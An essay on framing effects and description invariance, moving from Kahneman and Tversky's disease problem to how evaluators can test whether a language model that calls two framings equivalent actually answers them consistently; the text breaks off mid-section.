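# Why a system affirming two framings are equivalent does not show it treats them equivalently

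## Framing effects and the demand for consistency

A framing effect is a systematic difference between the answers people give to two descriptions of the same choice. Psychologists and economists have studied such effects in people since about 1980, and researchers now run similar experiments on language models. The standard example is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) put it to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia.

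Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, report how two groups of respondents chose between programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. The other group, of 155, read the same options described in terms of deaths: under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first programme.

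Subtraction is enough to match the options:

| Option | Wording | People who live | People who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure programme | Lives saved | 200 | 600 − 200 = 400 |
| Sure programme | Deaths | 600 − 400 = 200 | 400 |
| Gamble | Lives saved | 600 (chance 1/3) or 0 (chance 2/3) | 0 (chance 1/3) or 600 (chance 2/3) |
| Gamble | Deaths | 600 (chance 1/3) or 0 (chance 2/3) | 0 (chance 1/3) or 600 (chance 2/3) |

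The gamble also saves 200 people on average, since a third of 600 is 200. A cautious person can reasonably choose the sure programme, and a bolder person can reasonably choose the gamble. But it is hard to defend being cautious when the outcomes are described as lives saved and bold when the same outcomes for the same 600 people are described as deaths.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the reversal to the starting point from which people count gains and losses. A reader of the lives-saved version starts from 600 deaths and counts survivors as gains, while a reader of the deaths version starts from nobody dead and counts victims as losses. In prospect theory, their account of risky choice, each additional life saved or lost matters a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure programme. Losing 400 feels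 more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble. Other psychologists explain the result differently, and some dispute that the two versions convey the same facts.

The effect has replicated, but at a smaller size. In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries, each of whom had read one version. The odds of choosing the sure programme were roughly three and a half times as high with the lives-saved wording, compared with about nine times as high in the original study. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave US adults four scenarios (a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire). With the usual wordings, participants took the gamble in 23.8% of choices about gains and 47.5% of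 choices about losses. The framing changed many answers but did not reverse the majority preference, since participants still chose the sure option in slightly more than half of the choices about losses.

A framing is one way of describing a problem or an option, and two framings meant to convey the same facts make a framing pair. The net shift is the difference between the two framings in how often people choose an option. It was 50 percentage points in the original disease problem and about 24 in DeKay's data. Kühberger (2021), in *Risky choice framing by experience*, requires a framing effect to be "predictable and systematic", so it doesn't count if a person wavers and happens to answer differently the second time.

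Framing effects can occur without words like "saved" and "die". Kahneman and Tversky offered 85 people a game in two stages. The first stage had a 75% chance of ending the game with nothing. Players who reached the second stage would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and had to choose between them in advance. Another 81 people chose directly between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The two problems are identical, because a quarter of 80% is 20%. Yet 74% chose the $30 in the staged version and 42% in the direct one, with real money at stake. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people ignored the first stage, which was the same whatever they chose, and so thought of the $30 as certain.

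### Description invariance

These results violate description invariance, the requirement that a choice not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions the chooser is given. This principle is about as uncontroversial as any in rational choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman rank the main assumptions behind the standard theory of decision under risk by their appeal as norms. Many theorists had rejected the weakest of them, and some had questioned the rule that preferences should not run in circles. Tversky and Kahneman describe invariance as accepted by everyone and so basic that theories usually assume it without stating it.

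Ignoring the demand for consistency can also lose people money. Kahneman and Tversky asked 150 people to make two decisions together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance to gain $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance to lose $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss. The popular combination adds up to a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The unpopular one adds up to a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is $10 better in either case. When a separate group of 86 people saw the two totals worked out, all of them chose the better bet.

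Kahneman and Tversky also state invariance in a form that suggests an experiment. They say that if versions of a problem are "recognized to be equivalent when shown together", those versions "should elicit the same preference even when shown separately". Whether people recognize the equivalence and whether their preferences match are two different observations, and each needs a name.

A system, meaning here a person or a language model, affirms that two framings are equivalent when it has both in front of it and says that they are equivalent or should be treated the same. Its treatment of the framings is how it answers or acts when it meets each one separately. Someone who reads both versions of the disease problem side by side, subtracts 200 from 600 and says they are the same problem has affirmed their equivalence. Her treatment of them is what she chose last month, when she had read only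 one version, and what she would choose next month if she saw only the other.

In Kahneman and Tversky's sentence, the word "should" connects judging two framings equivalent with choosing the same way under both. It states a standard for choices, and a person can accept a standard and fall short of it. The 1986 paper separates the two more sharply: if the decision maker would, on reflection, see two descriptions as the same problem, the choices should match "even without the benefit of such reflection". People usually decide without that reflection. Tversky and Kahneman noted in 1981 that people facing a decision are usually unaware that another framing exists, though they would want their preferences not to depend on the framing.

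The original experiment measured only how respondents treated the framings. Each respondent saw one version and could not compare the two, so only the experimenters judged the versions equivalent.

### Between-subject and within-subject designs

The disease problem was a between-subject experiment, in which different groups answer the two framings. In a within-subject experiment, the same person answers both. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, explains what each can measure, using prices that six sports-card dealers quoted to male and female buyers. If each dealer meets only one buyer, the data give two averages, and the women's is $1.67 higher. If each dealer meets both, the average gap is $10, and each dealer's own gap is visible. Three dealers asked women for $20 or $25 more, two quoted the same price to both, and one asked a woman for $5 less.

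The same reasoning limits what anyone can conclude from the 72% who chose the sure programme in the lives-saved version and the 22% who chose it in the deaths version. Suppose that the two groups were alike and that each person had a settled answer to each version. At least 50 people in every 100 would then switch, if everyone who chose the sure programme in the deaths version would also have chosen it in the lives-saved version. At most 94 would switch, if the 72 and the 22 were entirely different people. The percentages are consistent with any figure in between. Inconsistency must therefore be common in the population, but the percentages cannot show that any particular respondent was inconsistent, because each respondent answered only one version.

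A net shift of zero is even less informative about individuals. If 20 people in 100 move from the sure option to the gamble when the wording changes, and another 20 move the opposite way, the group percentages do not change. But the disagreement rate, the share of paired answers that differ in either direction, is 40%. Only a within-subject design can reveal it. Frisch pointed out in 1989 that most framing research was between-subject and so left open whether a single person would treat the two versions differently. DeKay gives a similar warning about the 2026 results, which also come from comparing different people.

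Asking the same person both questions doesn't always work, because the first question can change the answer to the second. List describes an experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy in which participants judged a car salesman's lie about a car's condition. The lie cost the buyer $250 in repairs in one scenario and $1,000 in the other. Among people who saw only the $250 scenario, 36% called the lie very unfair, compared with 18% among people who saw both scenarios. Presumably the $250 lie seemed milder next to the $1,000 one.

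A participant who notices that the second question in a framing pair is the first one reworded may simply repeat the earlier answer. The participant has then in effect seen both framings together, so the matching answers are poor evidence of how they would have answered the second framing alone. Experimenters try to prevent this by putting unrelated questions or a delay between the versions. They cannot make participants forget the first version, but Kahneman and Tversky report that the disease effect survives even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes.

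### Prompts, context and sampling

Language models make some of this easier and some of it harder. A language model is a program that produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that its developer sets by training it on a great deal of text. The user supplies a prompt, such as a question. The context is the prompt plus any other text the model has to work from, such as the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation. From the context, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the context, and repeats the process until the answer is finished.

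A language model normally chooses each token partly by chance, a process called sampling. Given the same prompt, the same model can therefore recommend the sure programme on one run and the gamble on the next. Developers can reduce the randomness, even to the point of always taking the most probable token, but the resulting steady answer may hide a near tie between the two options.

A single pair of answers provides almost no evidence about framing effects, because a model's answers are sampled and can vary between runs. A model that picks the sure programme 60% of the time under either wording has no framing effect, but if it is asked each version once, its two answers will differ 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). Matching answers are equally weak evidence, since a model with a strong framing effect will sometimes give matching answers by chance. The evaluator has to ask each version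 many times and compare how often the model picks the sure programme under each.

An evaluator can, however, control a model's context in a way that no experimenter can with people. If the lives-saved version goes into one fresh conversation and the deaths version into another, the same parameters produce both answers, and neither context contains the other framing. (Some chatbots carry notes from one conversation to the next, and an evaluator has to switch that off.) This is a within-subject experiment without the carry-over that troubles List, and the evaluator can repeat it thousands of times. Putting both versions into one conversation would bring the carry-over back.

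The same isolation applies to anything the model has written about the pair. Suppose an evaluator shows a model both versions of the disease problem in a single prompt, and the model affirms, with correct arithmetic, that they are the same problem and should get the same answer. In the next conversation the model sees only the deaths version, and its earlier reply is no longer in its context. Measuring how the model treats the two versions takes many separate runs of each, and many more for every other framing pair that matters. The affirmation took only one prompt, so it would be convenient if it could replace those runs. How much can the evaluator infer from it about how the model treats the two versions?

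## When two framings count as equivalent

"Equivalent" has more than one meaning, and what an evaluator can infer from a system's affirmation depends partly on which meaning the system affirmed. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each entails the other. They are equally informative if a listener learns the same things from both, including anything the listener can infer from the speaker's choice of words. They are equivalent for a given decision if no difference between them is a reason to decide differently. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) combines the last two ideas in the term "information equivalence", which holds when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of framing.

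Two descriptions can be logically equivalent without being equivalent for a particular decision. If a four-ounce cup has two ounces of water in it, "half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent. But speakers are more likely to call the cup half empty if it was full earlier, according to experiments that McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) review in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. A nurse who hears "half empty" therefore has some evidence that the cup used to hold more. That evidence is relevant if she wants to know whether the patient has been drinking. It doesn't help her decide whether there is enough water to swallow a pill with, so the two descriptions are equivalent for that decision. Descriptions can also be equivalent for a decision without being logically equivalent. For example, "half full" and "at least a quarter full" may serve equally well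 for the pill.

### Fisher's principle

In *Description invariance*, Fisher (2023) works out which of these differences can excuse a different answer. Fisher starts with the simplest form of the principle and revises it each time a case shows that it is too strict or too lenient, for five versions in all.

In the simplest version, an agent evaluates any given object, whether a person, a property or a state of affairs, in the same way under alternative descriptions. This version is meant for agents who are perfectly rational and know everything. For example, Cicero and Tully are two names for the same Roman orator. Someone who knows everything about him can learn nothing from which name a speaker uses, and so has no grounds for rating Cicero's oratory above Tully's.

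The second version makes an exception for agents who do not know that the descriptions share an object, since real people don't always know this. Fisher imagines a history student who admires Cicero's speeches against Catiline and is unimpressed by Tully's legal defences, without realising that Cicero and Tully are the same man. The student isn't being incoherent, because they don't know they are judging the same person.

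That exception is too generous. A customer tries on several dresses. The last is yellow and, though she doesn't know it, made by the prestigious brand Givenchy. Her personal shopper then asks how either "the yellow one" or "the Givenchy one" fitted. Suppose she would rate the fit higher if asked about "the Givenchy one". She didn't know that the two were the same dress, so the exception would excuse her. But she has already worn the dress, and learning the brand gives her no new information about the fit. Fisher attributes the higher rating to snobbery.

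The third version excludes the customer by adding two conditions. The agent must think the descriptions might refer to different objects with different properties, and those properties, if real, must justify different evaluations. The student meets both, since two orators with different speeches can deserve different ratings. The customer fails the second, because a famous label does not make a dress fit better.

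Fisher thinks standard theories of rational choice tacitly assume something like this third version. By that standard, people who answer the two framings of the disease problem differently look irrational, since anyone can see that if 400 of 600 people die, 200 survive. Fisher's last two changes respond to arguments that this judgment is hasty.

### The "at least" reading

Subtraction shows that 200 saved is equivalent to 400 dead only if both numbers are exact. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, calls this argument "proof by arithmetic" and considers it shaky, because linguists agree that people often use a plain number to mean "at least" that number. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" means at least 400 will die, the first programme is better, because it could save more than 200 people and the second could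 save at most 200. A person who chooses the sure programme when it is described by lives saved, but gambles when it is described by deaths, may then be choosing sensibly both times.

Mandel tested this in an experiment first published in 2014. Participants read a version of the disease problem about 600 people at risk in a war-torn region, and Mandel asked them what the number in the sure option meant. Of these participants, 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who read the number as "at least". Mandel gave other participants a sure option that stated the whole outcome, such as 200 people being saved and 400 not being saved. In this group, the "at least" answers fell to 24%, the "exactly" answers rose to 59%, and the framing effect disappeared.

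These results are less decisive than they look. Participants sorted themselves into readers of "at least" and readers of "exactly", so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The "exactly" group was also less than a third of the sample, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect there. A better test, which Mandel also tried, is to add the word "exactly" to the problem and see whether the effect goes away. With the usual wording, 58% chose the sure option in the lives-saved version and 26% in the deaths version. With "exactly" added, 59% and 43% did. The gap between the two versions fell from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people in each group, a drop of that size could easily be chance.

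Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on their methods blog, repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using the same word in a yearly classroom demonstration. Over two years and 250 students, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving exactly 200 people, compared with 25% when it was described in terms of deaths. Fisher, who is sympathetic to Mandel's argument, cites this replication and a 2016 paper by Chick, Reyna and Corbin as showing that the "at least" reading cannot fully explain framing effects. DeKay also found a framing effect when both options were completely described, the condition in which Mandel's effect had vanished. McKenzie and colleagues add that the "at least" reading is implausible for gambles over sums of money, where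 framing effects also occur.

So the "at least" reading probably explains some people's answers, but not the effect as a whole. It still matters for judging an individual, whose answer it may explain. Fisher's fourth version of the principle allows for this because it depends on what the agent knows about the descriptions as she interprets them at the time. Someone who takes "400 will die" to mean "at least 400" does not know that it describes the same outcome as "200 will be saved", because on her reading it might not.

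### What a speaker's wording gives away

Different answers to two framings can be reasonable even if everybody reads the numbers as exact. A basketball scout can report that a player made 40% of his shots or that he missed 60%. People rate the player higher when they read "made". Speakers tend to choose "made" when the player shoots better than a typical player, and "missed" when he shoots worse. The wording therefore helps someone who doesn't follow basketball judge how good 40% is. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

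In *Framing effects and rationality* (2008), Sher and McKenzie show that if speakers are more likely to use wording A when some background condition holds, then hearing A makes the condition more probable than hearing B does. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of 100 players are better than typical, and that scouts use "made" to describe 70% of the better players and 40% of the rest, and "missed" to describe everyone else. They will use "made" for 35 better players and 20 others, so a listener who hears "made" should put the chance that the player is better than typical at 35 in 55, or 64%. They will use "missed" for 15 better players and 30 others, so a listener who hears "missed" should put that chance at 15 in 45, or 33%.

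"He made 40%" and "he missed 60%" entail each other, so whatever follows from one also follows from the other. Sher and McKenzie agree, but point out that an experimenter cannot give a participant a bare fact. The participant learns that *somebody said* "he made 40%", which is not logically equivalent to somebody's having said "he missed 60%".

There is good evidence that people do draw such inferences. Sher and McKenzie gave participants background on a research team that was either impressive or unimpressive and asked them to describe its record to a manager. Those given the impressive team were more likely to mention the number of successful projects rather than failures. In an experiment in Leong's *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (2020), one group read a framed description and wrote down what they took the normal standard to be. A second group saw those estimates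 alongside a full description that favoured neither framing. The second group's ratings still showed a framing effect, so the inferences were enough to produce one.

People may draw the inference even when it isn't justified. Leong asked 439 students to imagine recruiting for a team and to rate a player who had "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Some read that a fellow recruiter had chosen the wording, and others that a computer had picked it at random. A randomly picked wording reveals nothing about the player, so it should not have affected the ratings. But the students rated him higher under "made" in both cases, and the effect was not detectably smaller with the computer. Leong suggests that people draw the inference quickly and without noticing, and so can't switch it off when told it doesn't apply. In a repeated game between a speaker and a listener with opposed interests, however,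 listeners stopped responding systematically to the framing.

Information leakage therefore justifies a different answer only where the wording is a clue. So far, it does little to justify different answers to the disease problem. Both programmes are described in the same kind of wording, so the choice of "saved" would have to hint at something that favours the sure programme in particular. McKenzie and colleagues, who defend the leakage account, know of no one who has shown that it does.

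Fisher's fifth and last version extends the exception from the object to its context. Agents may also evaluate an object differently if they don't know that its context is the same under both descriptions, think it might differ, and would be justified in evaluating the object differently if it did. A novice who hears "made 40%" may reasonably suspect a weaker league than a novice who hears "missed 60%". The exception still doesn't cover the dress customer, because the label is not evidence of how a dress she has already worn fits.

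### The reflection test

Tversky and Kahneman appeal to what the decision maker would conclude on reflection, which offers a way to avoid arguing over such cases. Fisher calls this the reflection test. Kahneman wrote in 2000 that decision makers should consider both versions and judge for themselves whether they differ enough to justify different choices. Anyone who judged that they did not, but still chose differently, would be incoherent by their own standard, and no theorist would have to decide whether the versions were really the same.

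This test is fair to the decision maker, but it doesn't always give the result Kahneman expected. McKenzie and colleagues had people rate ground beef, compared with other beef on the market, once when it was described as "85% lean" and once when it was described as "15% fat". The two ratings differed for 45% of participants. The researchers then showed the descriptions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and invited changes. Only 15% of participants made any. Participants who had rated the beef differently were asked how reasonable that was, and their answers averaged 6.4 on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The other participants' answers averaged 3.3. By the reflection test, many of the people who showed the effect had done nothing wrong, though having just given two different answers, they had a motive to call different answers reasonable. In a version of the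 disease problem, people who had switched were also more inclined than the others to call switching reasonable. Frisch found a similar division of opinion in 1993.

Fisher's more basic objection is that comparing two framings and answering one of them are different tasks, which may lead the same person to read the same words differently. Someone who sees "made 40%" and "missed 60%" together naturally wonders why the experimenter is showing her both. The best explanation is that the numbers are exact, so both sentences describe the same performance. If she sees only "missed 60%", she has no such reason to read the number as exact and may take it to mean "at least 60%". If so, her judgment about the pair does not make her reading of the single framing unreasonable.

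Fisher doubts that people always know how they interpreted a question, so they may not notice or mention that their reading has changed. Their answers could then look inconsistent even to themselves, though each was reasonable when they gave it. She presents this as speculation that needs testing, but Mandel's results lend it some support. Supplying the missing half of the sure option cut the "at least" readings from 64% to 24%, and a reader who sees both framings of the disease problem together gets the same missing half.

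The objection depends on wording that can be read two ways, so it is much less persuasive for Simonsohn's students, whose materials contained the word "exactly". But when the wording is loose, a system may be right to affirm that two descriptions are equivalent as it reads them side by side, even though they are not equivalent as it reads them one at a time.

### Knowing that two acts are the same

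The arguments so far excuse people who lack some information or who have read the words differently. Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, also defends people who know that two descriptions fit the same thing. Shakespeare's Macbeth can prefer doing his feudal duty to murdering the king, and also prefer bravely taking the throne to doing his duty, while knowing that murdering the king and taking the throne are the same act. Bermúdez holds that this can be rational because each description brings out different reasons that bear on the act.

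Fisher replies that Bermúdez's proposal is partly meant to bring the theory of rationality closer to how people behave. If many apparent violations of invariance disappear once the principle is stated properly, there is less need to relax it. She grants that he has other arguments. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, thinks Bermúdez's reasoning is much harder to apply to plain numbers. "Murder" and "bravely taking the throne" stress different aspects of one act, whereas a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure give the same odds. It is hard to say what reason one brings out that the other does not. McKenzie and colleagues note that Bermúdez himself does not explain simple risky-choice effects in this way.

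They do offer a related defence, that a rational person's preferences can have gaps. Someone might give one feature of a product between two and three times the weight of another, without having settled on anything more precise. For her, an item that scores 5 on both features beats one that scores 4 on the weightier feature and 6 on the other, because the extra point on the weightier feature is worth two to three points on the other and the item loses only one. If the second item instead scores 4 and 7.5, the first loses two and a half points, and her values don't settle which is better. If different framings then lead her to choose different items, neither choice is worse by her own values.

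This is a good defence of her rationality, but she has still treated the framings differently, and so has Macbeth. Knowing that their inconsistency was permissible doesn't help anyone predict what they will do, or rely on them to act the same way whatever the wording.

### Three explanations of the same pattern

Suppose a person or a language model affirms that two framings are equivalent and then answers them differently. The system may be inconsistent, if it took both framings to convey the same facts when it met each one separately and still gave different answers. It may instead have reasonably read one framing differently when it met it alone, or taken the wording as a clue. Or the affirmation may be mistaken. For example, "20% of patients die within five years" sounds much like "20% of patients die of the disease within five years", but the second leaves out deaths from other causes.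 A system that calls these equivalent and then answers them differently is wrong about the equivalence, and its answers may be fine.

An evaluator can detect a mistaken claim of equivalence without consulting the system, by looking for a possible situation in which one description is true and the other false. For the two sentences about patients, a single death in a car accident is such a situation. Evaluators of language models need to make this check on every paraphrase they write.

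To tell a difference in reading from a real inconsistency, the evaluator has to find out how the system understood each framing when it had seen only that one. For the disease problem, the evaluator can use Mandel's question of whether "200" means at least 200, exactly 200 or at most 200. For the basketball player, the evaluator could ask whether 40% is high or low for the league. The evaluator should ask these questions after the system has answered, so that they cannot influence the answer. If the readings differ between the framings in a way that would justify the different answers, the system may well have been reasonable both times.

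Reports of this kind are fallible, if Fisher is right about how little access people have to their own readings, so the evaluator should also remove the ambiguity and run the test again. If the answers agree once the problem contains the word "exactly" or gives the league average, the difference was probably one of reading, but if they still differ, the inconsistency is probably real. Spelling out the whole outcome, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", is less useful because it completes the description but also shows the reader both framings at once. Kühberger describes an experiment by Druckman in which the framing effect disappeared with that wording, and observes that it's unclear why.

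## Why affirming an equivalence does not imply acting on it

Suppose that a framing pair has passed those checks. The wording contains "exactly", the system reads both versions as the evaluator meant them, and when it sees them together it affirms that they are the same problem and should get the same answer. It seems natural to expect that it will also answer them alike when it meets each one alone. To get from the affirmation to that expectation, the evaluator needs five premises:

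1. The affirmation expresses something the system accepts.
2. The system still has access to what it accepted when it later meets one framing alone.
3. It then thinks of the other framing.
4. The equivalence settles which answer to give.
5. The system's choice follows that conclusion.

Each premise is plausible, but the argument needs all five. If each had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, there would be about a 59% chance that all five hold.

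### Accepting and remembering

A respondent who wants to finish a survey can answer yes to "Are these the same problem?" without checking, because the question invites a yes. A language model may give the standard explanation of the disease problem because that explanation is common in its training text. It is still reasonable to start by taking an affirmation at face value, since people usually mean what they say about simple arithmetic, and someone who subtracts 200 from 600 without prompting has done more than agree. The evaluator can reduce the risk of unchecked or memorized answers by writing new framing pairs and asking respondents to show their working.

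A system also tends to keep accepting what it has accepted. As the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), people don't stop believing things when they fall asleep or change the subject. A language model has the same parameters in its next conversation, so whatever enabled it to recognise the equivalence is still there. But people forget reasoning they once followed. Someone might agree that Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game is the same as the direct gamble, then be unable to reconstruct the argument a month later.

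Confidence may also change with the situation. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, considers people who sincerely profess that death is not bad but tremble when they are about to die. On the view he defends, they may have been confident when they said it and become less confident in danger. Similarly, a doctor could be sure in a seminar that two descriptions of an operation are equivalent, and less sure with a frightened patient in the room.

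### Active and inactive belief

Even a lasting belief may not come to mind. *The Logic of Framing Effects* (Berto and Özgün, 2023) builds a formal model of this. In its example, physicians tend to favour surgery for some lung cancer patients when they read that 90% survive the first month, and tend not to when they read that 10% die in the first month. The arithmetic is too easy for a mistake in it to explain the difference. Physicians also have the concept of death, whereas the seventeenth-century king William III could believe that England could avoid war but not that it could avoid nuclear war, because he had no concept of nuclear weapons. Berto and Özgün suggest that when physicians read about survival, they may not be thinking about death.

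The model starts from the distinction between long-term memory, which stores a great deal, and working memory, which holds the little a person is thinking about now. Long-term memory consists of cells. Each cell combines some information, represented by the possible situations it leaves open, with a topic, which is what the information is about. A person *actively* believes a sentence if it passes two tests:

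- The sentence is true in every situation that the cell now in working memory leaves open.
- The topic of the sentence is part of that cell's topic.

A person *passively* believes a sentence if it passes the same tests against long-term memory, with the information and topics of all the cells combined. Every active belief is therefore also passive. A passive belief that isn't active is inactive, meaning the person has it but isn't thinking about it.

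Suppose there are only two possible situations. In the first, 90 of 100 patients survive the first month and 10 die. In the second, 80 survive and 20 die. A doctor has read that 90 survive, so she can rule out the second situation. Her long-term memory covers both survival and death, but the cell in her working memory is only about survival.

| Sentence | True in every situation she leaves open? | Topic | Actively believed? | Passively believed? |
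|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 survive | Yes | Survival | Yes | Yes |
| 10 of 100 die | Yes | Death | No | Yes |
| If 90 survive then 10 die, and the reverse | Yes | Survival and death | No | Yes |

The last row states the equivalence, which the doctor would affirm if asked. It is partly about death, so her belief in it is also inactive while she is thinking only of survival. Asking her whether the two figures are equivalent would bring both topics into her working memory, and she would say yes at once. But nobody asks her that when she reads a leaflet that gives only the survival figure.

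Some people surely make the conversion without prompting. Berto and Özgün say that everyone connects survival with death, and an actuary may hear "90% survive" and think "10% die" out of habit. But most decisions involve more than one number. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reproduces the full lung cancer problem from a 1982 experiment. In the survival version, 90 of 100 people who have surgery live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. For radiation therapy, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. To get the mortality version, a reader would have to subtract all six numbers from 100, and nothing in the problem suggests doing so.

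People can fail to recall even a single fact that they have every reason to use. Schwitzgebel imagines Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month and immediately realises he needs another route. The next day he drives towards the bridge and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. The day after that, he does the same thing. Schwitzgebel thinks Ben knows all along that the bridge is closed.

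Berto and Özgün's model is about human memory, but a language model's context resembles working memory in one respect. When the context contains only the deaths version, the language model's parameters may let it match that version with the lives-saved one, but the lives-saved version enters the context only if the language model writes it there while working out its answer.

The formal model cannot represent someone who has both topics in mind and still responds to the two descriptions differently. Under one of its rules, a person actively believes any sentence that follows by reasoning alone from something she actively believes, as long as its topic is in her working memory. So once the doctor is thinking about both survival and death, she must believe both figures. Berto and Özgün accept that framing can also work in other ways, for example through emphasis or word order.

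### Which answer should both framings get?

Suppose a respondent reads the deaths version of the disease problem and does think of the lives-saved version. She knows her answers should match, but they would match whether she chose the sure programme both times or the gamble both times. The equivalence rules out choosing different options in the two versions, but it gives her no reason to prefer either one.

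Sometimes other information settles which option to choose. In the pair of money decisions where most people chose the sure gain and the risky loss, adding up the outcomes shows that the unpopular combination is $10 better whatever happens. A person who has a firm opinion about one framing and none about the other can apply that opinion to both. In the disease problem, though, many people feel drawn to the sure programme under one wording and to the gamble under the other. Counting lives doesn't settle the choice, because both programmes save 200 people on average.

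Kahneman and Tversky consider a more general solution, which is to translate every version of a problem into one standard form before choosing. Business students, for example, are taught to think about total assets instead of gains and losses. But somebody has to choose the standard form, and knowing that the descriptions are equivalent doesn't help with that choice. Kahneman and Tversky ask whether people should judge a public health policy by its effect on all deaths, deaths from disease, or deaths from the particular disease under study.

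Someone can remember the equivalence, apply it and act on the conclusion every time, yet still treat the two framings differently. This inconsistency is easy to miss. A woman might, for example, trust whichever wording she is reading when the two pull her toward different choices. In March she reads the lives-saved version, reminds herself that it could be put in terms of deaths, and concludes that the sure programme is the right answer to both. In April she reads the deaths version, reminds herself of the other wording, and concludes that the gamble is the right answer to both. She could notice the conflict if she remembered her choice in March, but a language model answering in two separate conversations cannot compare its answers.

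### Accepting a rule and applying it

The remaining premise is that the choice follows the conclusion. Lewis Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is about how accepting a rule can fall short of using it. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He then challenges Achilles to make him accept that the two sides are equal to each other.

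Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant a third statement, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it down, and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles now needs him to grant that if all three statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, with the same result. When the narrator comes back some months later, the notebook is nearly full and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

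An evaluator who relies on affirmations can end up in the same position as Achilles in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The system agrees that equivalent problems should get the same answer, and that these two problems are equivalent. The evaluator then asks whether it would apply that principle if it saw only one of them, and it says that it would. The evaluator now has a third affirmation but still has not seen the system choose.

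Of course, the Tortoise is being deliberately obtuse. People who accept the premises of a simple argument usually draw the conclusion, and often act on it immediately. When Schwitzgebel hears that John has replaced Georgia as head of department, he starts taking his questions to John and putting his forms in John's box without having to work out each change. (He adds that he may still catch himself walking to the office to look for Georgia.)

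Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) gives a more ordinary example of this failure. A clever chess player teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The pupil learns to recite them all but still plays badly. The right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, and if it does, he may not see that it fits the position or how to apply it. Ryle concludes from this and from Carroll's puzzle that knowing a rule of inference means being able to reason in accordance with it, which is a skill and not an extra piece of information.

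Besson (2025) argues in *Knowing how to reason logically* that Ryle's positive account cannot properly explain how ordinary reasoners exercise their knowledge of logic. This disagreement is about what logical competence consists of, and it does not affect the example of the chess pupil, who plays badly on either view.

Other researchers also treat the step from belief to action as a separate problem. In psychology, *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence* (2025) argues that earlier theories did not explain when a particular belief influences behaviour, and its own account treats the inference from belief to behaviour as a distinct step. In logic, *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) rejects the rule that a person who intends one thing must also intend whatever she believes equivalent to it. For example, a patient may intend to have a tooth drilled and believe she will be in pain if and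 only if the dentist drills it, without intending to be in pain.

In a visual illusion, a false impression can persist even when the viewer firmly and correctly judges otherwise. *The Müller-Lyer illusion and the Cultural Byproduct Hypothesis* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes the Müller-Lyer figure as two equally long lines, one with arrowheads pointing inward and the other with arrowheads pointing outward. One line looks longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* notes that it still looks longer after the viewer has measured both with a ruler. One explanation is that the visual system doesn't have access to everything the viewer knows.

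Kahneman and Tversky write that framing effects "resemble perceptual illusions more than computational errors". When they showed respondents their conflicting answers to the disease problem, the respondents typically still wanted to avoid risk when the outcomes were described as lives saved and to take risks when they were described as lives lost, but they also wanted their answers to be consistent.

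The comparison is limited because a carpenter who knows about the illusion can ignore how the lines look and cut to the measured length. A judgment can therefore control what someone does without changing how things appear. But the carpenter has to suspect an illusion and measure, and a person who sees only one framing may not suspect anything. A ruler also gives the true length, whereas nothing comparable gives the right choice between the sure programme and the gamble.

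### Does someone who fails to act on an equivalence believe it?

One could object that these examples are not cases of belief. On a dispositional theory, believing something means being inclined to act, reason and feel in the ways that go with it. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so, but will also skate carefully and worry about falling through. By that standard, a person who says two framings are equivalent and then treats them differently doesn't fully believe what she said.

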